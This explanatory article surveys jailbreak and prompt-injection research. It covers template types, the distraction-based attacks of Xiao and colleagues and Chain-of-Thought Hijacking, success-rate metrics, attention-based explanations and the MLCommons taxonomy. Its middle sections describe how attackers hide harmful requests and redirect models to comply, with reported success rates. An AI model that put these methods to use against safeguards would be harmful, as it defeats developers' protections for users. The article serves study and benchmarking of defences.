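# Families and sources of adversarial prompts: distraction, automated generation and the limits of fixed jailbreak templates

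## What are adversarial prompts, templates and families?

An adversarial prompt is text written to make a language model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. It may be a paragraph of role-play, a question in Morse code, a string of apparent gibberish, or a long, tedious task with the real request in the middle. People write these prompts by hand, and programs generate them by the thousand. Developers and outside researchers collect them to test models and train defences, so what a collection includes and omits affects both the test results and the defences. Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary, and they often sort some prompts by how they work and others by how they were made within the same list.

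### How a model learns to refuse

During pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, some of it about poisons, weapons and fraud. Nothing at this stage trains it to refuse questions. Developers train it to refuse in a later stage, post-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to refine what the model can do and how it behaves.

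The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take pairs of prompts and good responses and adjust the model's internal numbers until those responses become more probable. If some of the pairs match a harmful prompt with a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a rule of thumb, based on 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, that when refusals make up about 5% of the training pairs, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people evaluate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.

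A model can refuse part of a request and still help with the rest. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training GPT-5 with a reward that penalises answers for breaking the company's safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and otherwise increases with helpfulness. When a user asks for the exact electrical set-up to ignite a firework charge, for example, the model withholds the figures and refers the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets.

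These methods use examples to teach the model a tendency, not a rule that it looks up, and they guarantee little about wording that is unlike the examples. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three post-training methods on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. No method met all three of their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability, and responds to small corrective edits. Many developers therefore add filters, which are separate programs that screen the prompt or the answer.

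### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt made to get past these safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, built an industry test for jailbreaks. They start from a seed prompt, which states the harmful request in plain words, and send it to the model both as it stands and in disguise. Any extra unsafe answers to the disguised version are then due to the disguise. They also separate the hazard (the harm at stake, such as fraud) from the attack (the technique that gets the model to comply), because any attack can be used with any request.

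In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), the judge decides whether an attack succeeded by comparing the model's response with the original (seed) request, never with the disguised prompt. The disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition, and a response that addresses only the disguise doesn't give the attacker what the original request sought.

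In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used the word "purple" as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content and prohibited any output containing it. The defences they tried, which fine-tuned the model or processed its input, failed to enforce even this simple rule. Suppose a developer has trained a model to obey the rule, and the model declines the seed request "What colour do red and blue paint make?" Any rewording that gets it to answer "purple" is a jailbreak.

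Prompt injection is a related problem. Assistants now read emails, web pages and files that their users did not write, and someone can hide an instruction in that material. A recipe page, for example, might contain a line telling the assistant to recommend a certain brand of pan. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, as getting refused content out of a safety-trained model. It defines an injection by how it works, which is that the attacker's text overrides instructions from the application or the user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. The hidden line about pans is an injection but not a jailbreak, because recommending a pan doesn't violate safety training. A trick question that gets refused content out of a bare model, with no instructions to override, is only a jailbreak.

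In the terms of *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), prompt injection gets the attacker's text in front of the model, and that text may contain a jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis also count "direct" injections, which the user types in person, so the distinction is less clear in practice than the recipe page suggests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer, and an injection as an outsider working against the user.

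### Templates

A template lets someone reuse a disguise that worked for one request on other requests. If q is the seed request and T is the template, the prompt sent to the model is T(q). Kim, Na and Choi (2025) use this notation in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* to distinguish three ways of building the prompt.

A fixed template *T* is text with a slot for a request *q*. The full prompt *T(q)* consists of the text *a* before the slot, then *q*, then the text *b* after the slot. Only *q* changes from one prompt to another. For the paint question, *a* might be a letter from an art teacher that ends "and here is what my pupil asked".

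A dynamic template has no fixed text. A language model or a set of handmade rules generates the whole setting around q, so the prompts for two requests may share hardly any sentences. For example, the paint question might appear in a radio play.

The embedded template, proposed by Kim, Na and Choi, falls between the other two. A language model receives an existing template together with q and rewrites the template so that the subject of q appears throughout, while keeping the layout. The art teacher's letter is still a letter, but the pupil, the homework and the spilled jars now all concern red and blue paint. Because a model does the rewriting, T(q) is sampled from a probability distribution and may differ each time.

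To test the idea, the researchers combined 22 harmful requests, two from each of 11 categories, with 20 templates to make 440 prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did the rewriting. It refused 119 times at first, but never after the researchers tightened their instructions. They then showed GPT-4o each finished prompt and asked which of the 22 requests it contained. GPT-4o chose correctly 86.59% of the time, which corresponds to 381 of the 440 prompts, compared with about 5% for random guessing. The rewriting therefore mostly preserved the requests, though roughly one prompt in seven had changed enough to be mistaken for a different request.

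The researchers also measured how varied the prompts were. They used an encoder to turn each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, then computed how far the prompts built from one template spread out in that space. By two of their four measures, the embedded prompts spread more than five times as widely as fixed ones. This is expected, because nearly all the text in a fixed template is identical from one prompt to the next, and this kind of spread reflects changes in wording and topic as readily as changes in how a prompt works.

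The evidence on effectiveness is weaker. GPT-4o answered the prompts and also graded the answers, from 1 for full refusal to 4 for full compliance. Embedded prompts averaged 2.40, against 2.29 for 1,500 dynamic prompts from WildJailbreak, a large model-written collection. These averages are mean grades, although Kim, Na and Choi call them attack success rates. The dynamic prompts drew full compliance more often despite their lower average. Kim, Na and Choi attribute this to vague requests in the dynamic set, which may be right. But the two sets also contained different requests in different proportions, so the gap of 0.11 cannot be attributed to the templates alone. They did not compare the success of embedded and fixed templates. The study does show that a model can spread a request through a template, usually without losing it.

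*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a dynamic attack as one that searches against a live target by trying a prompt, looking at the result and changing the prompt accordingly. It classes an attack as static if a language model rewrites the prompt once without access to the target's reply. By this definition, the WildJailbreak prompts in the comparison above are a static set because they were sampled beforehand and sent unchanged, even though a dynamic method generated them.

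### Families and sources

That confusion comes from treating two separate questions as one. The first is how a prompt works on the model. Prompts that work in the same way form a family, such as those that hide the request in a code or those that present it as fiction. The second is who or what produced the prompt. This is its generation source, which may be a person, a rewriting rule, a search algorithm or another language model. The paint question shows how freely families and sources combine.

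| Family | A person | A rewriting rule | An attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | writes a scene in which a painter teaches a child to mix colours | drops the question into a slot in a stock scene | writes a new scene after each refusal |
| Encoding | types the question in Morse code | converts any question to Morse code | tries one cipher after another until the target answers |

The prompts in each row share a mechanism but come from different sources. Each column shows two families from a single source, though an inventive person or model could produce many more.

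Real collections also show that a prompt's source does not determine how it works. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, lists 28 jailbreaks by mechanism and source. Nineteen rely on ciphers. Of these, 11 came through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, five from academic papers and three from professional testing organisations. The bug bounty alone supplied ciphers, invented personas, injections, disguised outputs and a long run of planted examples. The source column records only who submitted each jailbreak, and a bounty hunter may have had a model's help in writing it.

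Many classification schemes mix how an attack works with how it was produced. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by what they call the dominant mechanism. That description fits "shuffle-based" attacks, which all reorder or respace the text. But "LLM-based" attacks are grouped together because another language model wrote them, and they may work by fiction, flattery or anything else. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem for injections by classifying a text by its construction, regardless of the search method that found it.

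When a developer blocks the wording of one prompt, other prompts in the same family may still work. Timm and colleagues build their tests on this assumption. They expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because developers patch whatever circulates widely, so they take the mechanism from a public prompt and write new text around it.

### Access, budgets and success rates

An attacker's options depend on their access to the target model, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate how each change to the prompt would shift the output. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numbers. At the middle level, the attacker sees only outputs, including scores such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and so can tell a near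 miss from a flat refusal. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the text of the reply, as in an ordinary chat window. An attacker with only this access can still develop a prompt on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one.

The query budget, the number of calls to the target that the attacker may make, varies widely. Maple and colleagues allow a single prompt. GCG, a white-box method from 2023, runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can fail at all. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, care about the number of calls because each one gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. They point out that the usual success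 rate counts a success on the first query the same as one after hundreds.

That rate can be measured per attempt, as the share of all tries that succeed, or per request, as the share of seed requests for which at least one try succeeds within the budget. The two are easy to confuse. If ten requests get ten tries each and exactly one try per request succeeds, the rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per request.

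If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) work through an example in which p is 1%. An attacker who makes 90 attempts then has about a 60% chance of at least one success, without improving the prompt. Real attempts are seldom independent, and an attacker who learns from refusals should succeed more often than the formula predicts. Even so, readers can learn very little from a success rate reported without the number of attempts allowed, and the judge may also have miscounted the successes.

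### From shared prompts to automated search

The first widely known jailbreaks were written by hand. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users shared prompts on Reddit and other forums. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now". According to *TASO* (2025), such templates depended on human ingenuity and did not scale. They also became less effective as developers updated their models. Automated methods followed within months. In 2023 researchers published GCG, which uses the model's internals to optimise a string of tokens, AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR and TAP, in which an attacker model revises its prompts based on the target's replies. Later projects such as WildJailbreak used language models to write jailbreaks in bulk. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues still described automated attacks as slow, expensive and routinely worse than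 expert humans. By May 2026, however, Zhu and colleagues were calling an automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the strongest jailbreak against the filters that companies deploy.

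## How does a distraction prompt work?

A distraction prompt buries the seed request in a long, demanding, unrelated task. An attacker might ask a model to audit a museum's accounts and, as a side task, say what colour red and blue paint make. The method grew out of the finding that one irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic word problem can lead a model to the wrong answer. The jailbreak worked on models from 2023, and a related one worked on reasoning models from 2025, but it is less clear why the method works.

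### One irrelevant sentence in a sum

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, started with 100 school word problems that a model could solve with at least one common prompting technique. They added one sentence to each problem without changing its answer. For example, a problem about how many fairground tickets a girl still has to buy might also mention how far her neighbour rides to the bus station. The researchers varied whether the added sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with the people in the problem, and whether its number was close in size to the others. The combinations produced 58,052 problems, from which they tested a sample of 4,000.

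OpenAI's code-davinci-002, given one worked example in the prompt, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% with the extra sentence. With a technique that splits each problem into smaller questions, its accuracy fell from 94% to 77.5%. Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 original problems the model solved in every version they tried, and found 6 with the first technique and 18 with the second. This measure is harsh because the sample held about 40 versions of each problem and a single wrong answer counted as failure.

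The model could still do the sums. When it answered each problem 20 times, at least one answer was right for 99.7% of the problems, and a majority vote brought accuracy with the first technique back up to 88.1%. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped less, raising accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that irrelevant context still affected both the steps that newer models chose and their arithmetic, and that training on strong distractors improved performance.

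The finding by Shi and colleagues that irrelevant sentences disrupt arithmetic suggested the distraction attack, but it doesn't explain it. In their tests, accuracy was much lower when the added sentences were on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when they were off-topic (80.7%), presumably because the model mistook the on-topic sentences for part of the problem. A distraction prompt relies on an unrelated task. Also, a distracted model gets the sum wrong, whereas an attacker wants the model to answer the harmful request competently instead of refusing it.

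### Hiding the request, then bringing the model back

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, turned the idea into a method they call Distraction-based Adversarial Prompts. They instructed an attacker model to write templates that describe a very complex main task and leave a slot for a secondary one, where the seed request will go. The instructions ruled out role-play, the well-known trick of giving the model a character, because the researchers wanted to study something else. The attacker model never saw the harmful requests, so each finished template could take any of them.

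Concealment alone tends to spoil the answer. The target may comply but blend the request into the main task, so that the paint question is answered only by a remark in the audit about a purple wall. In one of the paper's examples, the target turned the request into scenes from a spy story. Xiao and colleagues therefore added a second part, called memory reframing. The template tells the target to begin its reply by agreeing and by announcing that it is leaving the main task for the side job. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own words, so a direct answer to the side job becomes a likely continuation of this opening. Xiao and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models give too much weight to nearby words and too little to the wider context.

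The third part is a search. The attacker model writes a template, and a program puts each of 50 harmful requests into the slot and sends the 50 prompts to the target. A judge decides which attempts succeeded, and the share of successes becomes the template's score. The attacker model sees the score and writes a new template, five in all. Xiao and colleagues call such a conversation a stream and ran ten of them side by side. A search can have several rounds, in which the best templates from one round serve as examples in the next, but their default was a single round. The budget is then:

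1 round × 10 streams × 5 iterations = 50 templates

50 templates × 50 requests = 2,500 queries to the target

Nearly all the work goes into the search for a template, before the attack. After that, the best template needs one query for each new request. Xiao and colleagues estimated from a larger run that success rose steeply up to about four to six streams or iterations and then leveled off.

A search of this kind improves whatever the judge rewards, so a lenient judge can lead it to templates that only appear to work. Xiao and colleagues trained a small classifier that reads both the request and the response, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of 200 test cases. When they used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead, the best template appeared to succeed on 79.3% of requests with GPT-3.5 as the target. When scored with their classifier, the same template succeeded on 42%.

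### What it achieved on the models of 2023

The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. "Best five" means that the attacker tries the five best templates in turn on each request and counts a success if any of them works.

| Target model | Plain request | Best template | Best five | Best template on 470 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 4.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 90.6% |
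| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | 70.0% | 87.3% | 59.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B with Meta's safety instructions | 0% | 28.7% | 40.0% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0% | 66.7% | 77.3% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0% | 64.0% | 80.7% | not reported |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0% | 38.0% | 44.0% | 46.8% |

These figures come from models that are now long out of date. Xiao and colleagues also told Meta and OpenAI about the attack before publishing it, and said that it might no longer work.

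The last column is the fairest test because the search tuned its templates on the 50 requests used for the middle columns. On the new requests, success fell by about ten points on LLaMA-2 and six on GPT-3.5. It rose on GPT-4, and reached 58% on another set of 100 questions, so the new requests were probably easier for that model. Templates also worked on models they weren't tuned on, though unevenly. One tuned on GPT-4 succeeded on 68% of requests against LLaMA-2, almost as many as the best template tuned on LLaMA-2 itself. A template tuned on LLaMA-2 succeeded on 24% against GPT-4. Other automated methods did better on some of the same models.

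Adding a second disguise often lowered the success rate. Encoding the request in Morse code cut success on LLaMA-2 from 70% to zero, perhaps because the model could no longer read it. But translating the request into Zulu raised the best-five rate on GPT-4 from 44% to 76%.

Xiao and colleagues tried three defences. A perplexity filter, which rejects text that a small language model finds improbable, stopped none of the attacks because the templates are fluent prose. Wrapping the user's prompt in a reminder to behave responsibly cut the attack's success rate from 38% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 70% to 24.7% on LLaMA-2. Showing the model one example of a refusal beforehand cut the rate from 66.7% to 6% on GPT-3.5, but only to 40.7% on LLaMA-2. The researchers reran their search against the reminder and the example, so the lower rates reflect some adaptation by the attacker. Xiao and colleagues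 also cite earlier work in which the reminder reduced a larger Vicuna model's win rate on ordinary requests from 83% to 64%.

### Taking the parts away

To find out which part made the attack effective, Xiao and colleagues ran an ablation, removing concealment and redirection one at a time and repeating the search. They used GPT-4 as the attacker model and gave it no example templates, since the examples already contained both parts. This setup is why the full method scores 34% here instead of about 70%.

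| Instructions to the attacker model | LLaMA-2, best template | LLaMA-2, best five | GPT-3.5, best template | GPT-3.5, best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34% | 60% | 34% | 44% |
| Without concealment | 2% | 4% | 34% | 40% |
| Without redirection | 36% | 50% | 8% | 12% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the method needs both hiding the request and redirection to do well across models. That is correct, but neither model clearly needed both. The attack worked on LLaMA-2 when the template hid the request, and the redirection made little difference. On GPT-3.5, the redirection worked, and hiding the request added nothing to the best template's score. If "distraction" were the same weakness in both models, removing concealment should have hurt the attack on both. The word describes how attackers build the prompt, and the same prompt seems to have worked on the two models in different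 ways.

Each cell in the table comes from one search on 50 requests, so 34% is 17 requests, 36% is 18 and 2% is one. When Xiao and colleagues repeated other searches, the best template's score had margins of up to about 14 points. The drops of 32 and 26 points are well outside that range, but the two-point rise on LLaMA-2 is a difference of one request, which is too small to be meaningful.

A bigger problem is that the rows may not isolate the effect of each component. The version without redirection still told the target to open with a cheerful agreement, and left out only the announcement that it was dropping the main task. Agreement may therefore contribute to the success rate in every row. The version without concealment only stopped teaching GPT-4 to hide the request, and GPT-4 may have found another framing. The judge also fails replies that stray from the request, just as it fails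 refusals. The success rate on GPT-3.5 may have dropped to 8% because the model refused more often, or because it kept complying but wrote spy stories that strayed from the request. In the second case, redirection would have made the answers more useful to the attacker without further weakening the model's safeguards. A count of refusals would show which explanation is right, but the ablation reports only successes.

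### Later versions and newer targets

The label spread to prompts that work differently. Cui, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion*, break the request into nested fragments, mix in related words, and present the result as a reasoning exercise in which the model must reassemble the sentence before responding to it. The attack takes one query. With GPT-4o as the judge, it succeeded on 98.3% of requests against GPT-3.5, 72.6% against GPT-4 and 63% against Llama 2. On a second set of 319 questions, human graders judged it successful on 75% against GPT-4o, 49% against Claude 3 and 47% against Llama 3.1, while automatic grading gave 98%, 61% and 55%.

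Here the request is the solution to the puzzle, so a model that ignores it can't solve the puzzle. In the museum audit, by contrast, an unrelated task competes with the request. Cui and colleagues attributed the success to weak multi-step reasoning, and they left open whether the method would still work against reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

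*GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used distraction on the attacker model. In this test, language models try to jailbreak one another, and some resisted writing the attacks. The researchers overcame this by embedding the assignment in a complex, unrelated narrative. Xiao and colleagues had found that the choice of attacker matters. Against GPT-3.5, templates by the weakly safeguarded Vicuna reached 66.7%, while templates by GPT-3.5 itself reached only 44%. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often their attacker models cooperated with and without the distraction, and the models were old ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. *GuardVal* is therefore little more than evidence that the researchers found the technique useful.

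*Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack on models that read images as well as text. The attack surrounds the pieces of a harmful request with other questions. Questions as far as possible from the request in meaning worked better than random ones. This is the reverse of the pattern in arithmetic, where on-topic sentences hurt performance most. The paper suggests that the model struggles to handle so many subjects, but it also notes that a random question may happen to touch on the harmful topic and trigger a refusal. Those refusals alone could explain the result, even if the model was not overloaded.

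In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) attacked reasoning models by putting a long, harmless puzzle, such as a sudoku or a logic grid, before the harmful request, so that the target reasons about the puzzle for minutes before it reaches the request. An attacker model revises the prompt after each reply to get longer reasoning and compliance. On 100 requests from a standard test set, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models succeeded between 5% and 22% of the time against the Claude model. The new attack also succeeded every time against four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Because the attacker could revise its prompts, these rates are not comparable with the single-query figures from Cui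 and colleagues.

So attackers could exploit the extra reasoning that Cui and colleagues thought might protect a model. It is less certain that the attack works because the reasoning is long. A pilot study by Zhao and colleagues on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, supports this explanation, since compliance rose from 27% with almost no reasoning to 51% with the usual amount and 80% when the prompt encouraged more. But when they attacked GPT-5-mini with 50 requests at each of three reasoning effort settings, they succeeded on 36 (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low and 34 (68%) at high, with no upward trend. Zhao and colleagues reply that the effort setting is related to the actual length of the reasoning but distinct from it. Even so, the 72% success rate at minimal effort suggests that the puzzle framing alone accounts for much of the attack's success.

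Distraction in this broader sense therefore still worked on commercial models in 2025, at rates well above those Xiao and colleagues had reported for GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues gave their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI before publishing, and several developers were looking into fixes. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 or reran the original 2024 templates on a reasoning model.

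### Is attention the cause?

Most of these researchers explain their results by attention. In a language model, attention is a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. If s_i is the model's relevance score for token i, its weight is

a_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

Attention weights sum to one, so if the existing scores stay the same, adding text makes every existing weight smaller. A request inside a long prompt will therefore tend to receive less attention than the same request alone, whether or not the prompt is a jailbreak. A drop in attention is weak evidence of distraction unless the comparison controls for prompt length.

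Xiao and colleagues did not account for this. Their evidence comes from a single prompt, in which the most sensitive word of the request fell from first to nineteenth in a ranking by attention, and its attention score fell from 1.0 to 0.27 on a scale from zero to one. They did not compare it with an unsuccessful prompt of similar length.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, have a better comparison. They attached a 60-token string to each of 100 harmful requests, optimised the string over 2,000 steps, and measured attention to the request just before the model began its reply. On Gemma 2, one of four open models they tested, the request typically received about 80% as much attention at the start of optimisation as it did without the string, and about 30% by the end. The string stayed the same length throughout, so length can't explain the fall from 80% to 30%. Attention declined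 similarly in attacks that rewrite templates and in attacks that supply many examples of compliance. Reduced attention to the request is therefore a plausible part of how jailbreaks work in general, but a poor way to tell distraction prompts from other attacks.

Hu and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect with a defence that concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens, and the attacks succeeded less often. They point out that the model could be attending to the harmful request again and refusing it, or attending only to the surrounding text and writing something harmless. The result supports the attention account only if the first explanation is correct.

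In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) made 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, and graded the answers by hand. In the 42 successes, the model tended to pay less attention to harmful words in the prompt and more to harmful words in its own reasoning. In one pair of examples, harmful words in the prompt received 4.3% of attention in the failure and 2.7% in the success, while those in the reasoning received 0.7% and 6.8%. But Lin and colleagues measured attention while the model was writing its final answer, when it had already decided whether to comply, so the pattern may be a result of compliance. A refusal that names the forbidden subject may draw attention to those words in the prompt, and a model that is carrying out the request has to keep referring to the request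 in its reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to a causal test. In Qwen3-14B they located a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks refusal. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%, so this signal controls refusal. They then gave the model the same puzzle and cut its reasoning off at different lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the signal weakened for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. Attention to the harmful request also fell relative to attention to the puzzle. When they switched off some of the attention heads (the components that compute how much weight each token gets) in which that fall was clearest, the refusal signal weakened more than when they switched off heads at random.

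In this last step they measured the signal, not whether the model complied more often. Switching a head off also differs from redirecting its attention. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) indicates that the difference matters, because safeguards survive the removal of the safety-related heads it examines but fail when an attack redirects those heads' attention. That supports the idea that misplaced attention can defeat a safeguard, although it is in some tension with the effect that Zhao and colleagues got from removing heads. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to take a distraction prompt that works, restore the model's attention to the buried request without changing anything else, and see whether the model refuses again.

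## How are adversarial prompts sorted into families?

Researchers have sorted adversarial prompts in dozens of ways, and the resulting schemes rarely match. Damianakis and Psounis collected 44 schemes, published between 2022 and September 2026, for classifying jailbreaks and prompt injections, and examined all 1,488 categories in them. Of these, 779 describe how the attack text is built. The other 709 describe things such as what the attacker wants, how the text reaches the model or what access the attacker has.

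### Five bases for a classification

The simplest way to sort adversarial prompts is by the harm sought. Prompts that ask for help with fraud are grouped together, whatever trick they use. This suits a regulator or a company deciding which failures matter most, but it doesn't help an engineer work out what to repair. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) separated harm from technique early on, and sorted the techniques by the level of language they act on, from spelling and word choice up to sentence structure, meaning and context.

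A second way to sort adversarial prompts is by the part of the system they attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of four targets by six techniques, based on STRIDE, a standard checklist of software threats. Of the grid's 507 detailed entries, 401 came from a review of 932 security studies and 106 from reasoning about possible threats, so it can reveal attacks that no benchmark tests. The grid is less useful for a bare chat model, because every attack arrives through the same text box.

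The families discussed so far group prompts by how they work. This grouping helps testers choose varied attacks and helps developers guess which other prompts will still work after a patch.

Some researchers sort prompts by the weakness they exploit. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three such weaknesses. Competing objectives means that training to be helpful conflicts with training to be safe. Mismatched generalisation means that the model can read an input, such as a cipher, that its safety training didn't cover. Lack of robustness means that small changes to the input change the answer. Developers would probably find this the most useful way to sort prompts, since it suggests what to fix. It also requires the most evidence, because the person sorting has to know why each prompt succeeded.

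The final way to sort prompts is by generation source, which helps estimate how easily an attacker could produce more. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives every attack two independent labels. "Search" describes how the attack generates and revises candidate prompts, and "Carrier" describes how it packages the request. With both labels, a researcher can hold the packaging constant and test whether a better search makes a difference.

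### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, has made the most elaborate attempt to sort attacks on a single basis. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) was published in February as version 0.7 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark and contains no scores. Version 0.5 had grouped its attacks under loose descriptive labels, so users couldn't tell which kinds of attack a model resisted, or whether a better score meant a better model or just a different mix of attacks.

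The taxonomy is a tree. It has four families, eight categories and seventeen "leaves", the most specific entries. The labelling guide contrasts two kinds of attack within each family:

| Family | What the attacker manipulates | The two kinds | The paint question in this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | the wording, while keeping the meaning | plain and transfer perturbations | misspells "red" and "blue" |
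| Encoding Abuse | the form in which the model receives the text | Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas | puts the question in a field of a data file |
| Overt Carriers | the rules, by openly replacing them | direct overrides; role-play and templates | tells the model that its rule about colours no longer applies |
| Composition and Ordering | the arrangement of the parts | context framing; fragment assembly | splits the question into pieces for the model to join |

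Maple and colleagues set six requirements for the tree:

- It covers only what an attacker can do with a single prompt, which leaves out long conversations and tampering with training data.
- The top level divides attacks by mechanism, and not by harm or by system component.
- Each prompt has exactly one leaf.
- Each branch divides by a single criterion.
- Each category contains prompts that a tester can actually run.
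- The tree covers all the major families, so that familiar role-play prompts don't crowd out the rest.

The one-leaf rule, which places each prompt in only one category, matters most. If a prompt sits in two categories, a tester counts it twice, and two organisations that label the same collection may report different success rates for each category. Maple and colleagues assign a prompt by its dominant mechanism, and leave it out of the scheme for now if no mechanism clearly dominates.

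To build the tree, they adapted a procedure from information-systems research. They searched four academic databases for attacks published between 2015 and 2025 and added collections from GitHub, since several important jailbreaks had circulated among practitioners before any paper described them. Under a separate rule, they included attacks that had become prominent through press coverage, rapid uptake or interest from standards bodies. They then drafted a tree from existing knowledge and tried to place every collected attack in it. When an attack fitted two branches or none, they first tightened the definitions, and split or merged branches only if that failed. After each change, they sorted the whole collection again. An attack that still didn't fit could get a trial branch, which they kept only if it improved the tree's explanatory power.

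Maple and colleagues stopped revising the tree when a full round changed nothing. By then, every leaf had to contain at least one real attack, every attack had to fit exactly one leaf, and no two entries could describe the same mechanism. The tree also had to stay small enough for practitioners to use. These are sensible stopping rules, but they test the tree only against the collection that shaped it. The researchers also sorted reusable types of attack, whereas the one-leaf rule applies to every individual prompt, and a type can clearly belong to one leaf even when some of its prompts do not.

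### Does it follow its own rules?

Maple and colleagues say that a prompt's place in the tree should depend only on what an observer can see in the prompt. The division between plain and transfer perturbations doesn't meet that standard, because it depends on how an edit was made and whether it was meant for reuse, and neither is visible in the text. In a plain perturbation, an attacker edits one prompt by hand. A transfer perturbation is meant for reuse and comes from an automated rewriting program or a long campaign of probing.

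The paint question could be reworded as "Which hue results from combining red and blue pigment?" That sentence belongs under "local paraphrase and rewording" if a person wrote it for the occasion, but under "paraphrase-based transfer" if a program found it while searching for rewordings that work on many models. The target receives the same words either way, so it can't respond differently to the two. Under the stopping rule against two entries for one mechanism, these leaves should have been merged.

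The division has some merit. The transfer branch also contains "adversarial triggers", short strings that an attacker finds by systematic search and attaches to many different requests, and a reader can often recognise these on sight. Maple and colleagues also suggest that hand edits probe local gaps in a filter, while reusable ones exploit weaknesses that recur. That would be a real difference in mechanism, but a tester would have to run the prompt on several models to find it. Benchmark builders know where each prompt came from and can assign the leaf from their records. The taxonomy is harder to apply to prompts from a forum or a company's logs, whose origin nobody knows.

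Maple and colleagues also take the source of a prompt into account under Composition and Ordering, where they include search procedures that refine a prompt over many rounds. Damianakis and Psounis likewise describe the taxonomy as mixing search methods with mechanisms. The sixth requirement lists translation among the attacks a taxonomy should cover, but Maple and colleagues exclude attacks that use other languages, so the Zulu version of the distraction attack has no leaf in their taxonomy.

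For version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, in October 2026, Maple and colleagues adopted the tree without changes and implemented twelve attacks, with at least one in each of the eight categories. Each attack belongs to one leaf, so at least five of the seventeen leaves went untested.

### Seven families, with overlaps allowed

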